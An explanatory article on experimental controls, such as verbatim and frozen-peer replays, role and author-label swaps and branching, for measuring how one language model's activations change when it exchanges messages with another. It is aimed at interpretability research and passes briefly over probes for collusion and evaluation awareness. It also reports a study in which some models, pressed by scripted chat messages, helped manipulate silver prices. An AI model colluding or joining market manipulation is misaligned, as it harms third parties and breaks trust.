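# Replay and Provenance-Swap Controls for Comparing Activations When AI Models Interact

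## What is an interaction effect in a model's activations?

Language models now exchange messages with one another to check code, divide up tasks or debate questions. As a model processes these messages, it computes internal numbers called activations, which change from message to message. Researchers can record them if they have the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. An interaction effect is the part of the change in activations that comes from exchanging messages with another model, rather than from reading more text or working longer. To isolate it, researchers rerun the conversation with one thing altered and compare the activations. Some reruns are replays, which feed recorded messages back into a model. Others are provenance swaps, which keep a message's text fixed but change where it appears to come from.

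Suppose a researcher has two models discuss how long two pipes take to fill a tank together, if one pipe alone needs six hours and the other needs three. The first model correctly answers two hours. The second averages the two times and argues for four and a half hours. The researcher studies the first model's activations, so it is called the focal model, and the second is called the peer model. She scores uncertainty in the focal model's activations, and the score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over six rounds.

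The peer may have made the focal model uncertain, but the score could also have climbed for other reasons. By the sixth round, the focal model has gone over the same problem six times, its prompt has grown to several times its original length, and the prompt includes a wrong answer with an argument for it. The score might have climbed just as far if the model had worked alone for six rounds, or if it had been given the same wrong answer from a textbook.

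### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, has 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position using information from earlier positions, which most models gather through attention, an operation that weighs the earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at the last token of the peer's message depends on that message and everything before it, but not on anything after it.

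One activation has thousands of components, and few of them mean much singly. Researchers therefore look for a linear direction, a vector v of length one that points the way activations tend to move when some property is present. The score of an activation a is its projection onto that direction:

s = a · v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

where d is the number of components. A common way to find v is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, average the activations on each side, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 such pairs. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as real use and the other as a test. The paper kept these pairs apart from the texts it went on to score, and it scored those texts along random directions too, as a baseline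 for the real one.

A probe is a direction of this kind, or any other simple classifier that researchers fit to read a property off the activations. They have fitted probes for emotions and, in groups of agents, for collusion. A probe is named after the labels used to fit it, but an "uncertainty" probe may also respond to anything that correlated with uncertainty in those prompts, such as topic or length. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) check for this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a study of debates among copies of the same model, by refitting their probes on shuffled labels. In a long exchange, a direction that fits the first message may also no longer fit by the last, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports.

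The researcher must also choose a read-out position, the token position at which she compares activations across conditions. She could use the last token of the prompt or average over all its tokens, but the prompts in two conditions seldom end alike or have the same length. Batra and colleagues avoid this problem by appending the same unfinished answer line to every conversation and reading the activations at its final token, just before the model would name its choice. That token is then identical in every condition, and only the text before it differs.

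### How the peer's words reach the focal model

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that a model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens and that the model only continues this sequence. A chat template converts a list of messages into that sequence. It marks each message with a role, usually using special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural purpose and no linguistic content.

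*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes four common roles. The system role holds instructions and constraints. The user role holds outside input, which need not come from a person. The assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, and the tool role holds the structured results of tool calls. The special tokens that mark these roles vary considerably. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but their templates mark user messages with different tokens.

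None of the four roles means "another model", so developers who build systems of several models usually put a peer's words in a user message. In *Multi Turn and Stakholders Conversations Using Agents SDK*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer limited to the user and assistant roles describes putting several named speakers into one user message. Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building such systems, does something similar automatically. It inserts the previous agent's whole output into the next agent's prompt, after the previous agent's name and the word "said", according to a developer's question on Google's forum, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*.

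Debate studies differ in how they present the models' answers to one another. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the other models' answers with the words "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents". *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) used a shorter label, "agent 0 response is", and listed all agents' answers anonymously, so a model's own previous answer appeared in the list without being marked as its own.

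In the case of the pipes, the program might hand the focal model this text:

> One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours, and another fills it in 3 hours. How long do they need together? Another AI model answered: "4.5 hours. The two times average out, so your figure of 2 hours is too low." Consider this answer and give your own.

The template places one marker before the text to open a user message and another after it to close the message. Many templates then add a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The prompt therefore contains two indications of source: the user role, which the template supplies, and the words "Another AI model", which the program supplies. It contains no other indication of source, so the focal model would have received the same tokens if the researcher had typed the quoted sentences herself.

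Likewise, the assistant role presents text as the focal model's own without guaranteeing that the model wrote it. For example, Hugging Face documents prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of an assistant message and the model continues it.

### Five candidate causes

The simplest explanation for the rising score is that later rounds involve more turns and more computation. Every round adds tokens, and the focal model can rework the problem with each token it writes. Reconsidering the problem a second or third time might make the model less sure of a correct answer, even without a peer.

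The content of the message could also raise an uncertainty score. "4.5 hours" contradicts what the focal model wrote, and the remark about averages gives a reason, though a bad one. Text that contradicts an earlier answer could have this effect wherever it came from.

The message also has a stated source. The focal model might process the same two sentences differently if the prompt attributed them to a teacher, or if they appeared in the assistant role, as if the model had written them.

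A live peer's next message also depends on what the focal model has just said. If the focal model explains that the rates of flow add together, a live peer can dispute that step, but a recorded message cannot respond to it because it was written before the explanation.

The last candidate, which is easy to overlook, is the focal model's own text. In a live run, the focal model writes its own turns, and this on-policy text may affect its activations differently from text that someone else wrote and placed in the assistant role. Its turns also stay in the prompt, so once it has written "I am no longer sure", the uncertainty score in later rounds may reflect that phrase as much as anything from the peer.

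Each cause calls for a different alteration.

| Possible cause | Control that varies it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More turns and computation | No-peer baseline, read after each successive round | The task and the absence of a peer |
| Content of the message | An edited message, or neutral filler of equal length | Role, stated author and place in the prompt |
| Stated source | Role swap or author-label swap | The text of the message |
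| Responsiveness | Frozen-peer replay, set against a live run | The task, the role and the stated author |
| Focal model's having written its own turns | Text from another source in place of its replies | The peer's messages and the assistant role |

### The controls

Verbatim replay is missing from the table because it varies none of the five causes. The researcher feeds the focal model exactly the token sequence it processed in the live run. Since a model computes its activations from its weights and input tokens, the replay should produce the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. Those differences set the noise floor, the size of change that she should not interpret. A log of who wrote what may not be enough for this replay. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* distinguishes the session, a lasting record of every message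 and tool call, from the working context, the prompt that the program assembles for one call from selected history and other material. Google's toolkit also gives each logged event an author field, which helps trace a message to its sender. But the focal model's activations depend on the working context, so the researcher has to save the exact tokens of that context.

In a frozen-peer replay, the researcher keeps the peer's recorded messages fixed while the focal model writes new replies. The new replies may differ from the old ones, and the recorded messages then contain objections to things the focal model did not say this time.

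A role swap moves the text to a different role in the chat template. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) places a byte-identical claim in five conditions and changes only the role around it. The paper also records the exact opening and closing tags for each model, because the same role corresponds to different tokens in different model families. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) treats user and system as external roles, in contrast to the model's own messages, so moving text from user to assistant changes more than moving it from user to system. Moving a peer's message to the assistant role can also break the format if the message lands next to one of the focal model's replies, because the prompt then contains two assistant messages in a row, which most models do not support, according to Hugging Face.

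An author-label swap keeps the role the same and changes the wording that names the author, for example from "another AI model" to "a human". Batra and colleagues use a variant that swaps the focal model's previous opinion with a peer's response, so that each text appears under the other's label. They also vary whether the slot labeled "own" comes before or after the peers' responses, to distinguish an effect of the label from an effect of the text's position.

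In the no-peer baseline, the focal model gets the same task and number of turns but sees no peer message. In the version that Batra and colleagues call reflection, the model receives the question and its own previous response in every round, but not the other agents' responses. This makes the prompt shorter, so a difference between the two conditions could be partly due to length. In other experiments, the same researchers control for length by replacing peer messages with a repeated neutral sentence of matching token length. They also vary the content by cutting messages down to the answer alone or to the reasoning without the answer.

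In a broad sense, an interaction effect is the whole difference between a live run and the no-peer baseline. This includes whatever a wrong answer about pipes would do to any model that read it. In the narrow sense, an interaction effect is only the part of that difference that depends on the peer's responsiveness. Suppose the score is 0.2 without a peer and 0.9 with either a live peer or a frozen one. The peer's messages have raised the score, which is an interaction effect in the broad sense, but there is no evidence of one in the narrow sense because the score was just as high when the peer could not respond.

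## Can a verbatim replay change the activations?

A verbatim replay cannot change the activations, apart from small rounding errors, because it uses the same model weights and input tokens as the live run. If the replay gives clearly different activations, the tokens or the model differed from the live run, or the live model received something besides text.

### Why the same tokens give the same activations

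Write the sequence of tokens as x = (x₁, …, x_T). The weights fix the computation in every layer, so the activation h at layer ℓ and position t is a function of the tokens up to that position:

h(ℓ, t) = f_ℓ(x₁, …, x_t)

The function has no argument for who wrote the tokens, when they arrived or whether the sender is waiting for an answer. If the live and recorded sequences contain the same tokens in the same order, the function returns the same activations for both. In the pipes example, the researcher could shut the peer down, wait a week and feed the sixth-round prompt to the focal model again, and the uncertainty score would still be 0.9.

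Random sampling does not prevent a replay from reproducing the activations. Models usually draw the next token at random from a probability distribution, so two live runs can produce different text from the same prompt. But the model computes its activations before the draw, and the draw affects later activations only through the token it selects. The replay feeds in the recorded tokens instead of drawing again, so the researcher does not need the random seed.

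Inference engines, the programs that run models, also save work by caching keys and values, the intermediate vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. These vectors are functions of the earlier tokens, so in principle reading them from the cache is the same as recomputing them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) describes the two methods as mathematically equivalent, although they round differently.

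Some models have a recurrent state, a running summary that they update with each token: s_t = g(s_{t−1}, x_t). Each state is computed from the previous one, so s_t depends only on the initial state s₀ and the tokens x₁ to x_t. The argument therefore holds for these models too, provided that the replay starts from the same initial state and feeds in the whole sequence. A replay that started at the peer's last message would lack everything the state had accumulated from earlier tokens.

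### What a matching replay means

In a system that exchanges only text, a peer can affect the focal model's activations only by changing that model's input. A replay that reproduces the score of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that there was no interaction effect. If the focal model "only responding to its input" ruled out such an effect, no exchange of text could ever count as interaction.

A matching replay is also not evidence that an interaction took place. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about companies that run models for customers. A customer can check a company's work by recomputing the activations for the text it returned, but a dishonest company could pass this check perfectly by writing arbitrary text and running the model over it. The match proves that the model's activations on that text are as claimed, but not that the model generated the text.

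A verbatim replay preserves even the peer's responsiveness, because the tokens reflect it. When a live peer disputes the step that the focal model has just explained, the recording contains both the explanation and an objection that fits it. The replay also preserves the message's content, role and stated author, and the focal model's own wording. Finding out which of these properties affects the activations requires a rerun that changes one of them. For responsiveness, that rerun is the frozen-peer replay, while verbatim replay is for checking the experimental setup.

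### Rounding and batching

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, two orders of addition give results that differ in the last binary digit, while both give the same result in the 32-bit format float32.

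The order of addition varies because inference engines save time by processing several requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that low-level GPU programs split long sums into parts, and that the split depends on the batch size. A prompt's rounding errors therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), names this varying load as the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers.

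Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the effect on activations directly. He ran the same short texts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and computed the relative difference ‖a − a′‖ / ‖a‖ between the activations a and a′ from two runs. The table shows his results when only the batch size changed. Float16 is another 16-bit format, with finer precision than bfloat16 but a smaller range.

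| Number format | Median relative difference at the last prompt token | Texts with a different first generated token | Texts with different tokens by token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 0.0013 to 0.0017 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | Zero for Llama and Qwen, about 0.0000005 for Gemma | None | None |

The errors barely grew from layer to layer and had no consistent direction. Khatri also trained probes to recognize sentiment and spam. When he changed the batch size or the number format, only 0.076% of their classifications at the last prompt token changed. The tests used single texts of at most 128 tokens without a chat template, so the figures indicate the likely scale of the noise in a long conversation but don't replace measuring it.

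Much more changes if the focal model writes its replies again. A rounding error can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. At the twentieth generated token, the verdicts from Khatri's probes differed between the two runs in 12.9% of cases where the runs had produced different tokens, against 0.15% where the tokens matched. Rerunning the prompt therefore cannot replace feeding in the recorded tokens, even if the model always picks the most probable token.

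Gond and colleagues also found that two runs often produce the same text for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverge. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the length of one reasoning model's answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens when the GPUs and batch size changed.

A replay also takes a different numerical path from the live run. The focal model computed its live replies one token at a time, using the cache. A replay can process the whole recorded sequence in a single pass, which is faster and yields the activations at every position. Chodavarapu and Xu compared cached with uncached computation and found that the choice of token flipped at a rate of about 1.1% in float16 and never in float32. In their main experiment, however, the text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, and in one model the activations were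 almost unrelated after the first layer. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain this, given how small Khatri's differences were, so the two paths probably differed in some other way as well. It is safest to take the activations for the live condition from a replay too, so that every condition follows the same path.

Researchers often generate text with a fast engine and then record activations with a more flexible library, which adds to the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's token choices differed between the engine vLLM and Hugging Face's library about as much as they would if the cache were compressed to 8 bits. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. In some such models, the choice of subnetwork can depend on which other texts are in the batch. The activations then depend on more than the focal model's tokens,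 even with exact arithmetic, so the researcher should run each sequence by itself.

To detect rounding noise, a researcher can run the same tokens at several batch sizes and compare the activations. Using float32 nearly removes the noise but takes more memory. Another remedy is to use GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source engine SGLang adopted them. In the hardest of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34% and did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Different engines can also produce identical numbers, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports for vLLM and a training program, TorchTitan, on a small Qwen3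 model. Switching from bfloat16 to float16 reduces the noise about eightfold, but activations can exceed float16's range. This happened with Gemma-3-4B in Khatri's runs, and the model returned no valid numbers at three of the four layers he recorded.

### When the tokens differ

If the activations in a replay differ from those in the live run by much more than about 1%, the most likely cause is that the token sequences differed, even if the conversation looks identical on screen.

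The same string can correspond to several token sequences. A model might write "rates" as one token or as "r" followed by "ates", but a log that stores only the word loses this difference, so a researcher who converts the log back into tokens may get the other version. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a training program has to process tokens that the model wrote earlier. NVIDIA lists it among three causes of mismatched probabilities in conversations with several model calls. The rule in Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* is never to re-encode tokens after decoding them. vLLM can return the exact token IDs for both the prompt and the reply if the request sets "return_token_ids".

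The training program should process exactly the tokens that the engine consumed and produced, a principle that LMSYS (2026) calls token-in-token-out. Besides retokenization, LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* names two ways to violate it, both involving the chat template. One is lossy re-rendering, in which the template writes out an earlier message slightly differently, for example with different spacing in a tool call. The other occurs with models that write hidden reasoning before they reply, because some templates delete this reasoning from earlier turns when they build the next prompt.

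If a model's reasoning is deleted between rounds, no single transcript can reproduce the activations from both rounds. In the first round, the focal model wrote "2 hours" after several lines of reasoning. In the second round, its prompt contained "2 hours" without those lines, so the same words had different activations. The researcher therefore has to save the tokens of each call separately and replay the calls one by one.

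The surrounding program can also change the prompt. It may drop or summarize the oldest messages when a conversation outgrows the model's limit, or insert today's date into the system message. If it keeps notes between conversations, it may have saved one about the exchange the researcher wants to replay, and the rerun's prompt would then include that note.

| Source of mismatch | How to detect it | How to remove it |
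|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | The text matches but the token IDs differ | Store token IDs and feed those in |
| Deleted reasoning | The log contains reasoning that the next prompt lacks | Save and replay each call separately |
| Truncated context | The saved prompt lacks the oldest messages in the log | Use the saved prompt, or apply the same limit and the same rule for cutting |
| Timestamps | The first differing token belongs to a date or time | Set the program's clock to the recorded time |
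| Memory outside the transcript | Retrieved notes or tool results differ | Restore the memory as it was before the call, or insert the recorded text |

Feeding in the saved token IDs avoids all five problems in the replay itself. The problems still matter for the other conditions, because the researcher will create those by editing the conversation and sending it through the same program. Her intended change would then come with unintended ones, such as a new date or a missing message.

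If the researcher saved the live run's activations but not its token IDs, comparing the live and replayed activations at an early layer can reveal a token mismatch. At the third layer, Khatri found relative differences of about 0.003 when two runs were processing the same token and about 1 when they were processing different ones. A threshold of 0.1 separated the two cases well. This check only shows whether the current token differs, so the researcher has to apply it at every position.

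### Models that exchange activations

The argument so far assumes that only text passes between the models. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, built a system that passes an activation from one model to another. They pause model B after layer j, take the activation a that model A computed at layer k for the last token of its own prompt, and combine it with B's activation b at the last token of B's prompt. They tried adding a and b, averaging them, and replacing b with a. Model B then continues from layer j + 1 and writes its answer.

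In one test, A reads that a person is at a certain landmark, and B must name the country the person is in. Replacing b with a worked almost as well as giving one model both prompts. B's text contains only the question and the answer, and the landmark reached B entirely through the vector. A replay of B's tokens would match the live run at every position before the last token of the prompt. From that token on, it would match only in the layers below the point of injection.

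B's activations h are still a function of its inputs, but one of those inputs is now the vector a, so h = f(x, a). To replay the exchange, the researcher must record a at full precision, the layer j and token position where it entered, and the rule that combined it with b. If the two models represent information differently, Ramesh and Li first multiply a by a learned matrix W, which she must also record. She needs the source layer k only if she wants to recompute a from A's prompt instead of storing it.

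The records a researcher needs depend on how the models communicate. In CIPHER, an earlier method that Ramesh and Li describe, a model sends averages of token embeddings (the vectors it looks up for its tokens), weighted by the probability it assigns to each token. Recording only the most likely token would lose most of that message, so the researcher has to save the averaged vectors. If one model passes its cache to another, she has to save the keys and values for every layer and position, along with the positions they occupy in the receiving model's sequence.

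### Verifying the pipeline and setting the noise floor

The following procedure combines these checks. The first two steps test the program that builds the prompts, and the others measure the noise.

1. **Save every call to the focal model.** Record the token IDs of the prompt and the reply, any vectors that entered from another model, the exact version of the weights, the number format and the engine. A changed model is easy to notice if its activations are on file. Karvonen and colleagues could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly using the activations of two tokens.

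2. **Rebuild each prompt from the log and compare its token IDs with the saved ones.** The first token that differs usually identifies the cause. Matching replies are not enough, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that token probabilities can vary between runs without changing the text.

3. **Replay the saved tokens several times.** Vary whatever will vary in the study, such as the batch size and the GPU. Repeating an identical setup on a deterministic engine would give a difference of exactly zero, which says nothing about the noise between conditions whose prompts have different lengths.

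4. **Compute the differences at each layer and read-out position.** Use both the relative difference and the change in the score itself.

5. **Choose a threshold.** One option is the value that 99% of the differences between replays stay below. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds in a similar way, by pooling results from several setups that they accepted as correct.

6. **Change one token on purpose.** If the peer's "4.5" becomes "4.6", positions before the change should stay below the threshold and the changed position should exceed it. If not, the comparison is misaligned or too insensitive.

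The fourth step includes the score because the relative difference alone can mislead. Since the direction v has length one, the score can shift by at most the length of the difference between the two activations:

|s − s′| = |(a − a′) · v| ≤ ‖a − a′‖

Suppose an activation has length 50 and the relative difference is 0.01. The two activations are then 0.5 apart, so the score could shift by up to 0.5, which is most of the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. If the error were spread evenly over 4,096 components, the typical shift would be only 0.5 / √4096, or about 0.008. Khatri found that the errors tend to be larger along the directions in which the activations vary most, so the researcher can't rely on either figure and has to measure the shift along v. If the shift is too large, she can average the score over replays at different batch sizes. In Khatri's data, each batch size behaved like an independent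 draw of rounding noise, so the errors should partly cancel.

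## How can a frozen transcript test whether the peer's responsiveness matters?

A frozen-peer replay reuses the peer's recorded messages, so nothing the focal model writes can change the peer's next message. If the focal model's activations differ from those in a live run, the peer's responsiveness may be the reason. The main weakness of this design is that the recorded messages soon reply to things the focal model never wrote, which could also cause the difference.

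No published study appears to compare a focal model's activations with a live peer and with a frozen transcript, at least among arXiv papers since mid-2025. The available evidence comes from human experiments with the same design and from language-model experiments that include only part of it.

### Running the replay

Call the focal model's replies f₁, f₂, … and the peer's messages p₁, p₂, …. In a live run, each peer message depends on the replies before it. The replay then works as follows:

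1. Record a live run and save the tokens of every call.
2. Give the focal model the question, its recorded first answer f₁ and the peer's first message p₁. So far the tokens are the same as in the live run, so any difference in activations should stay within the noise floor.
3. Let the focal model write a new reply, f₂′. Insert the recorded p₂ whatever the reply says, let the model write f₃′, and continue to the last round.
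4. Ask the same final question at the end of both runs, in exactly the same words, and compare the activations at its last token.
5. Repeat this with many recordings and average the difference.

If sᵢ is the uncertainty score at the end of live run i, and sᵢ′ is the score at the end of the replay that reuses its peer messages, the estimate over n recordings is

D = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′)

Each peer message appears once in the live condition and once in the frozen condition, so both conditions contain the same peer texts overall but pair them with different replies.

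A single recording would not be enough, because two runs can end very differently by chance. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript, had language models play a silver trader who receives a fixed series of chat messages from another bank, UBS. Some of the messages ask the trader to help manipulate the price. Five runs of Ministral 3 14B differed only in the random seed. In three of them, the model never traded as UBS asked, while in the other two it did so for 83% and 50% of the requests.

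The researcher can also ask the final question after every round, using a copy of the conversation so that the question does not affect later rounds. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) question their agents this way every five rounds in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*.

### Why the read-out needs an identical question

Suppose the focal model's second reply begins "The rates add up" in the live run and "Averaging would be wrong" in the replay. A token-by-token comparison would match the activation for "rates" with the activation for "would". These would differ by far more than rounding noise because the words differ, as Khatri's runs showed. If one reply is 40 tokens longer, even identical words later in the conversation will be at different positions. Averaging the activations over each reply avoids the alignment problem, but the average still depends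 heavily on the reply's content.

Asking the same final question in every condition makes the words at the read-out position identical, but the activations there can still depend on what came before. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) show this for single messages in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*. They recorded a model's activations at fixed tokens after a message, then ran the model again with the message removed or its tokens shuffled. Pasting the recorded activations into the second run reproduced over 96% of the answer changes that the message had caused on a question-answering dataset. Activations recorded after a different message reproduced only 41% of the changes in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. These experiments varied the content of a message, not whether its sender could respond.

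Reading activations at an identical question does not separate the peer's influence from that of the focal model's own new replies, which also stay in the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes the general problem that, in a dialogue with memory, the whole history confounds behavior at any given round. The agents in that study therefore see only the previous round and are not told which response was their own. This restriction stops effects from compounding, but it would also remove most of what a responsive peer can build on in a long conversation.

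### Live partners and recordings in human experiments

Psychologists faced the same question when they asked whether infants react only to their mother's expressions or also to the fact that she is responding. In 1985, Murray and Trevarthen reported a "double video" experiment in which four two-month-olds and their mothers saw each other over a closed television circuit. The researchers later showed each infant a recording of the mother from the live session. Her expressions and voice were the same, but their timing no longer depended on the infant. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* reports that the infants looked at their mothers significantly less during the replay.

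The still-face procedure is an alternative to replay. The mother plays normally, then stares at her infant with a neutral expression, then plays again. From about two months of age, infants pay less attention and show less positive emotion during the blank phase. But a blank face is also strange, and infants may be reacting to that. Replay keeps the mother's normal expressions, and *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes it as the more stringent test of whether infants expect a response. Having a language model's peer suddenly send empty messages would raise the same problem as the still face.

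The original study tested only four infants, and because a replay has to follow the live session that supplies the recording, infants who were getting tired might have looked away anyway. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999) returned to the question with infants of the same age in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* summarizes similar comparisons with toddlers, in which children in their second year were more likely to play with and imitate people who responded over video chat than the same people in pre-recorded videos. An experiment with language models avoids the problem of tiredness because the researcher can start the live and frozen runs from the same saved tokens.

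Lenay and colleagues pioneered an experiment for adults called perceptual crossing, and *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* traces its design to the double-video studies. Two people in separate rooms each use a computer mouse to move along an invisible line. Each feels a tap on the hand when their position meets the other person's avatar, a static object, or a "shadow" that copies the avatar's movements at a fixed distance. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* explains that all three produce the same tap, and that participants click when they think they have met the other person. The shadow moves just as a human does, but its movements do not respond to touch because the partner feels nothing when someone touches it.

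A later experiment, *A Minimal Turing Test*, compared a live partner with a recorded human trajectory. Participants could tell the two apart when they saw the other agent moving, but did no better than chance when they only heard a sound at each crossing. The paper concludes that crossings alone seem to carry too little information to show whether a partner is responding.

This criticism applies to language models. If the peer only writes "I disagree, it is 4.5 hours", a live peer and a frozen one will send almost identical messages, and the replay will show no difference. A null result is informative only if live peers tailor their messages to the replies. The researcher can check this before looking at activations, for instance by having raters match peer messages with the replies that prompted them.

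In a perceptual-crossing study of ten pairs, *The Feeling Is Mutual* found that people perceived the other's presence more clearly when both players had recognized each other, but not when only one had identified the other correctly. Two models in a live run can also adapt to each other, whereas in a frozen replay only the focal model can adapt. The difference between the two conditions therefore includes any effect that requires both sides to adapt, as well as the focal model's reaction to being answered.

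### When the recorded peer loses the thread

In the live discussion about the pipes, suppose the focal model writes, "In one hour, the first pipe fills a sixth of the tank and the second fills a third." The peer objects, "You can't add a sixth and a third, because the pipes run at different speeds." The focal model replies, "I see why that looks odd, but both amounts go into the same tank." The peer answers, "If you admit it looks odd, you should drop your answer."

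In the replay, the focal model explains the same solution differently: "Suppose the tank holds 12 liters. The pipes deliver 2 and 4 liters an hour, so they need 2 hours." The peer's recorded objection to adding a sixth and a third comes next, although nobody has mentioned either fraction. The focal model asks which fractions the peer means. In the next recorded message, the peer says that the focal model has admitted its answer looks odd and should drop it.

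The uncertainty score might be higher than in the live run because the conversation is confusing, or lower if the model gives the peer's messages less weight because they don't respond to its own. Either way, the difference D would not be zero, and a researcher could mistake the effect of an incoherent conversation for the effect of losing a responsive partner. The problem tends to grow with each round, because every misplaced message can push the model's next reply further from the recorded one.

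Margolin's experiment contains a mismatch of this kind. The UBS messages come from real chats between traders, but most conditions leave out the human trader's side, so UBS continues with the scheme whatever the model has just said. On days with chat but no trading, Gemma 3 12B refused 44% of UBS's proposals when the wording was neutral, 62% when UBS stressed possible gains, and 2% when UBS stressed losses. The fixed script therefore fit the model's replies better under some wordings than others, which complicates comparing the wordings.

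### Branching one turn before the read-out

The simplest way to limit the mismatch is to run the conversation live until the last peer message and change only that message. The researcher saves the conversation just before the peer's final turn, then continues it twice, once with the live peer's reply and once with a message the peer wrote at the same round of a different run. In both versions, the final question comes before the focal model can write anything new. The versions share all earlier messages, so at most one message can fail to fit the conversation.

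*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) uses a related method to study conversations between people and an AI assistant. It changes one human utterance and reruns the assistant with the same history and task state. It does not simulate whole conversations because such simulations had differed from what people did.

Swapping the last message also changes its content, so one pair of continuations is not enough. A researcher can take two live runs on the same question, with histories A and B and final peer messages a and b, and score all four combinations:

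R = ½ [s(A, a) + s(B, b)] − ½ [s(A, b) + s(B, a)]

Each history and each message appears once in the matched combinations and once in the swapped ones, so their separate effects cancel, leaving the effect of receiving the reply written for that history. If the matched combinations scored 0.9 and 0.8 and the swapped ones 0.7 and 0.6, R would be 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.2. Pairing the recorded conversations afterwards without rerunning the focal model would produce pseudo-pairs, which don't measure this effect.

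Branching can miss effects that build up over a conversation. Margolin changed the latest UBS message and the earlier history separately at the same saved moments, and measured the probability that the model would place an order in UBS's favor. With neutral wording throughout, the probability was 18.3%. Adding pressure or incentives to the latest message alone raised it to between 24.6% and 29.7%. When the pressure was in the history and the latest message was neutral, it averaged 40.7%. Those histories also contained the model's own replies, and replacing the replies with scripted agreement raised the probability by 14.6 points in a related experiment. So a responsive peer could have a large influence over six rounds even if the effect at the last turn is small. Branching at several rounds would partially check for this.

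### Matching for coherence

Another option is to keep the full replays but compare only those that make sense. Raters who do not know the condition score how well each peer message fits the reply before it, and the researcher then compares live and frozen runs with similar scores. *A Minimal Turing Test* similarly used a recorded trajectory that participants had already correctly judged to be human.

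A researcher who keeps only the replays that stay coherent is selecting them by something that happened after they began. A replay is most likely to stay coherent if the focal model happens to repeat what it said in the live run, and that is more likely on easy questions. The replays that are kept may therefore be the ones in which the peer's responsiveness mattered least.

The focal model can detect responsiveness only from how well the peer's messages fit the conversation. If every recorded message fitted perfectly, a live peer could have written the same transcript, so perfect matching would remove the effect along with the confound. Plotting the difference in activations against the coherence rating is more useful. If the difference appears only in replays that raters find nonsensical, confusion is the more likely explanation. If it also appears in replays whose messages are merely less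 specific than a live peer's, the case for responsiveness is stronger.

### A live peer that sees the wrong message

The researcher can also keep the peer running but, before each of its turns, have the program replace the focal model's latest reply with one from another run on the same question. The focal model then receives the peer's response to the substitute. The peer resembles the shadow in perceptual crossing, which follows a live person's movements but does not react when the player touches it.

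Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, used a related method, a yoked control, with small agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent had a feedback channel that normally echoed the token it had sent. In the control, the channel carried a token the same agent had sent in a different episode, so the feedback kept its usual statistics but had no connection to the current episode.

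The main advantage over a recording is that the researcher can control the size of the mismatch. A substitute that gives the same answer for a different reason produces a slightly misplaced reply, while one that gives a different answer produces an obvious contradiction. The peer also remembers its own earlier messages, so it is less likely to repeat itself or refer to a discussion that never happened. But it will still sometimes argue against things the focal model didn't say, so the coherence ratings are still needed.

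The substitute has to concern the same question. Batra and colleagues measured how often a change of answer was already settled before the model wrote any new reasoning, and found a gap of 43.0 percentage points between debating models and models that only reflected on their own answers. When they inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap fell to 4.6 points. A comparison that used a substitute about a different question would therefore mainly test whether the message's relevance matters.

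Branching gives the clearest result of these designs for a single turn, so it is a sensible first experiment. The misinformed live peer is better suited to effects that take several rounds to appear.

### What experiments with language models have measured

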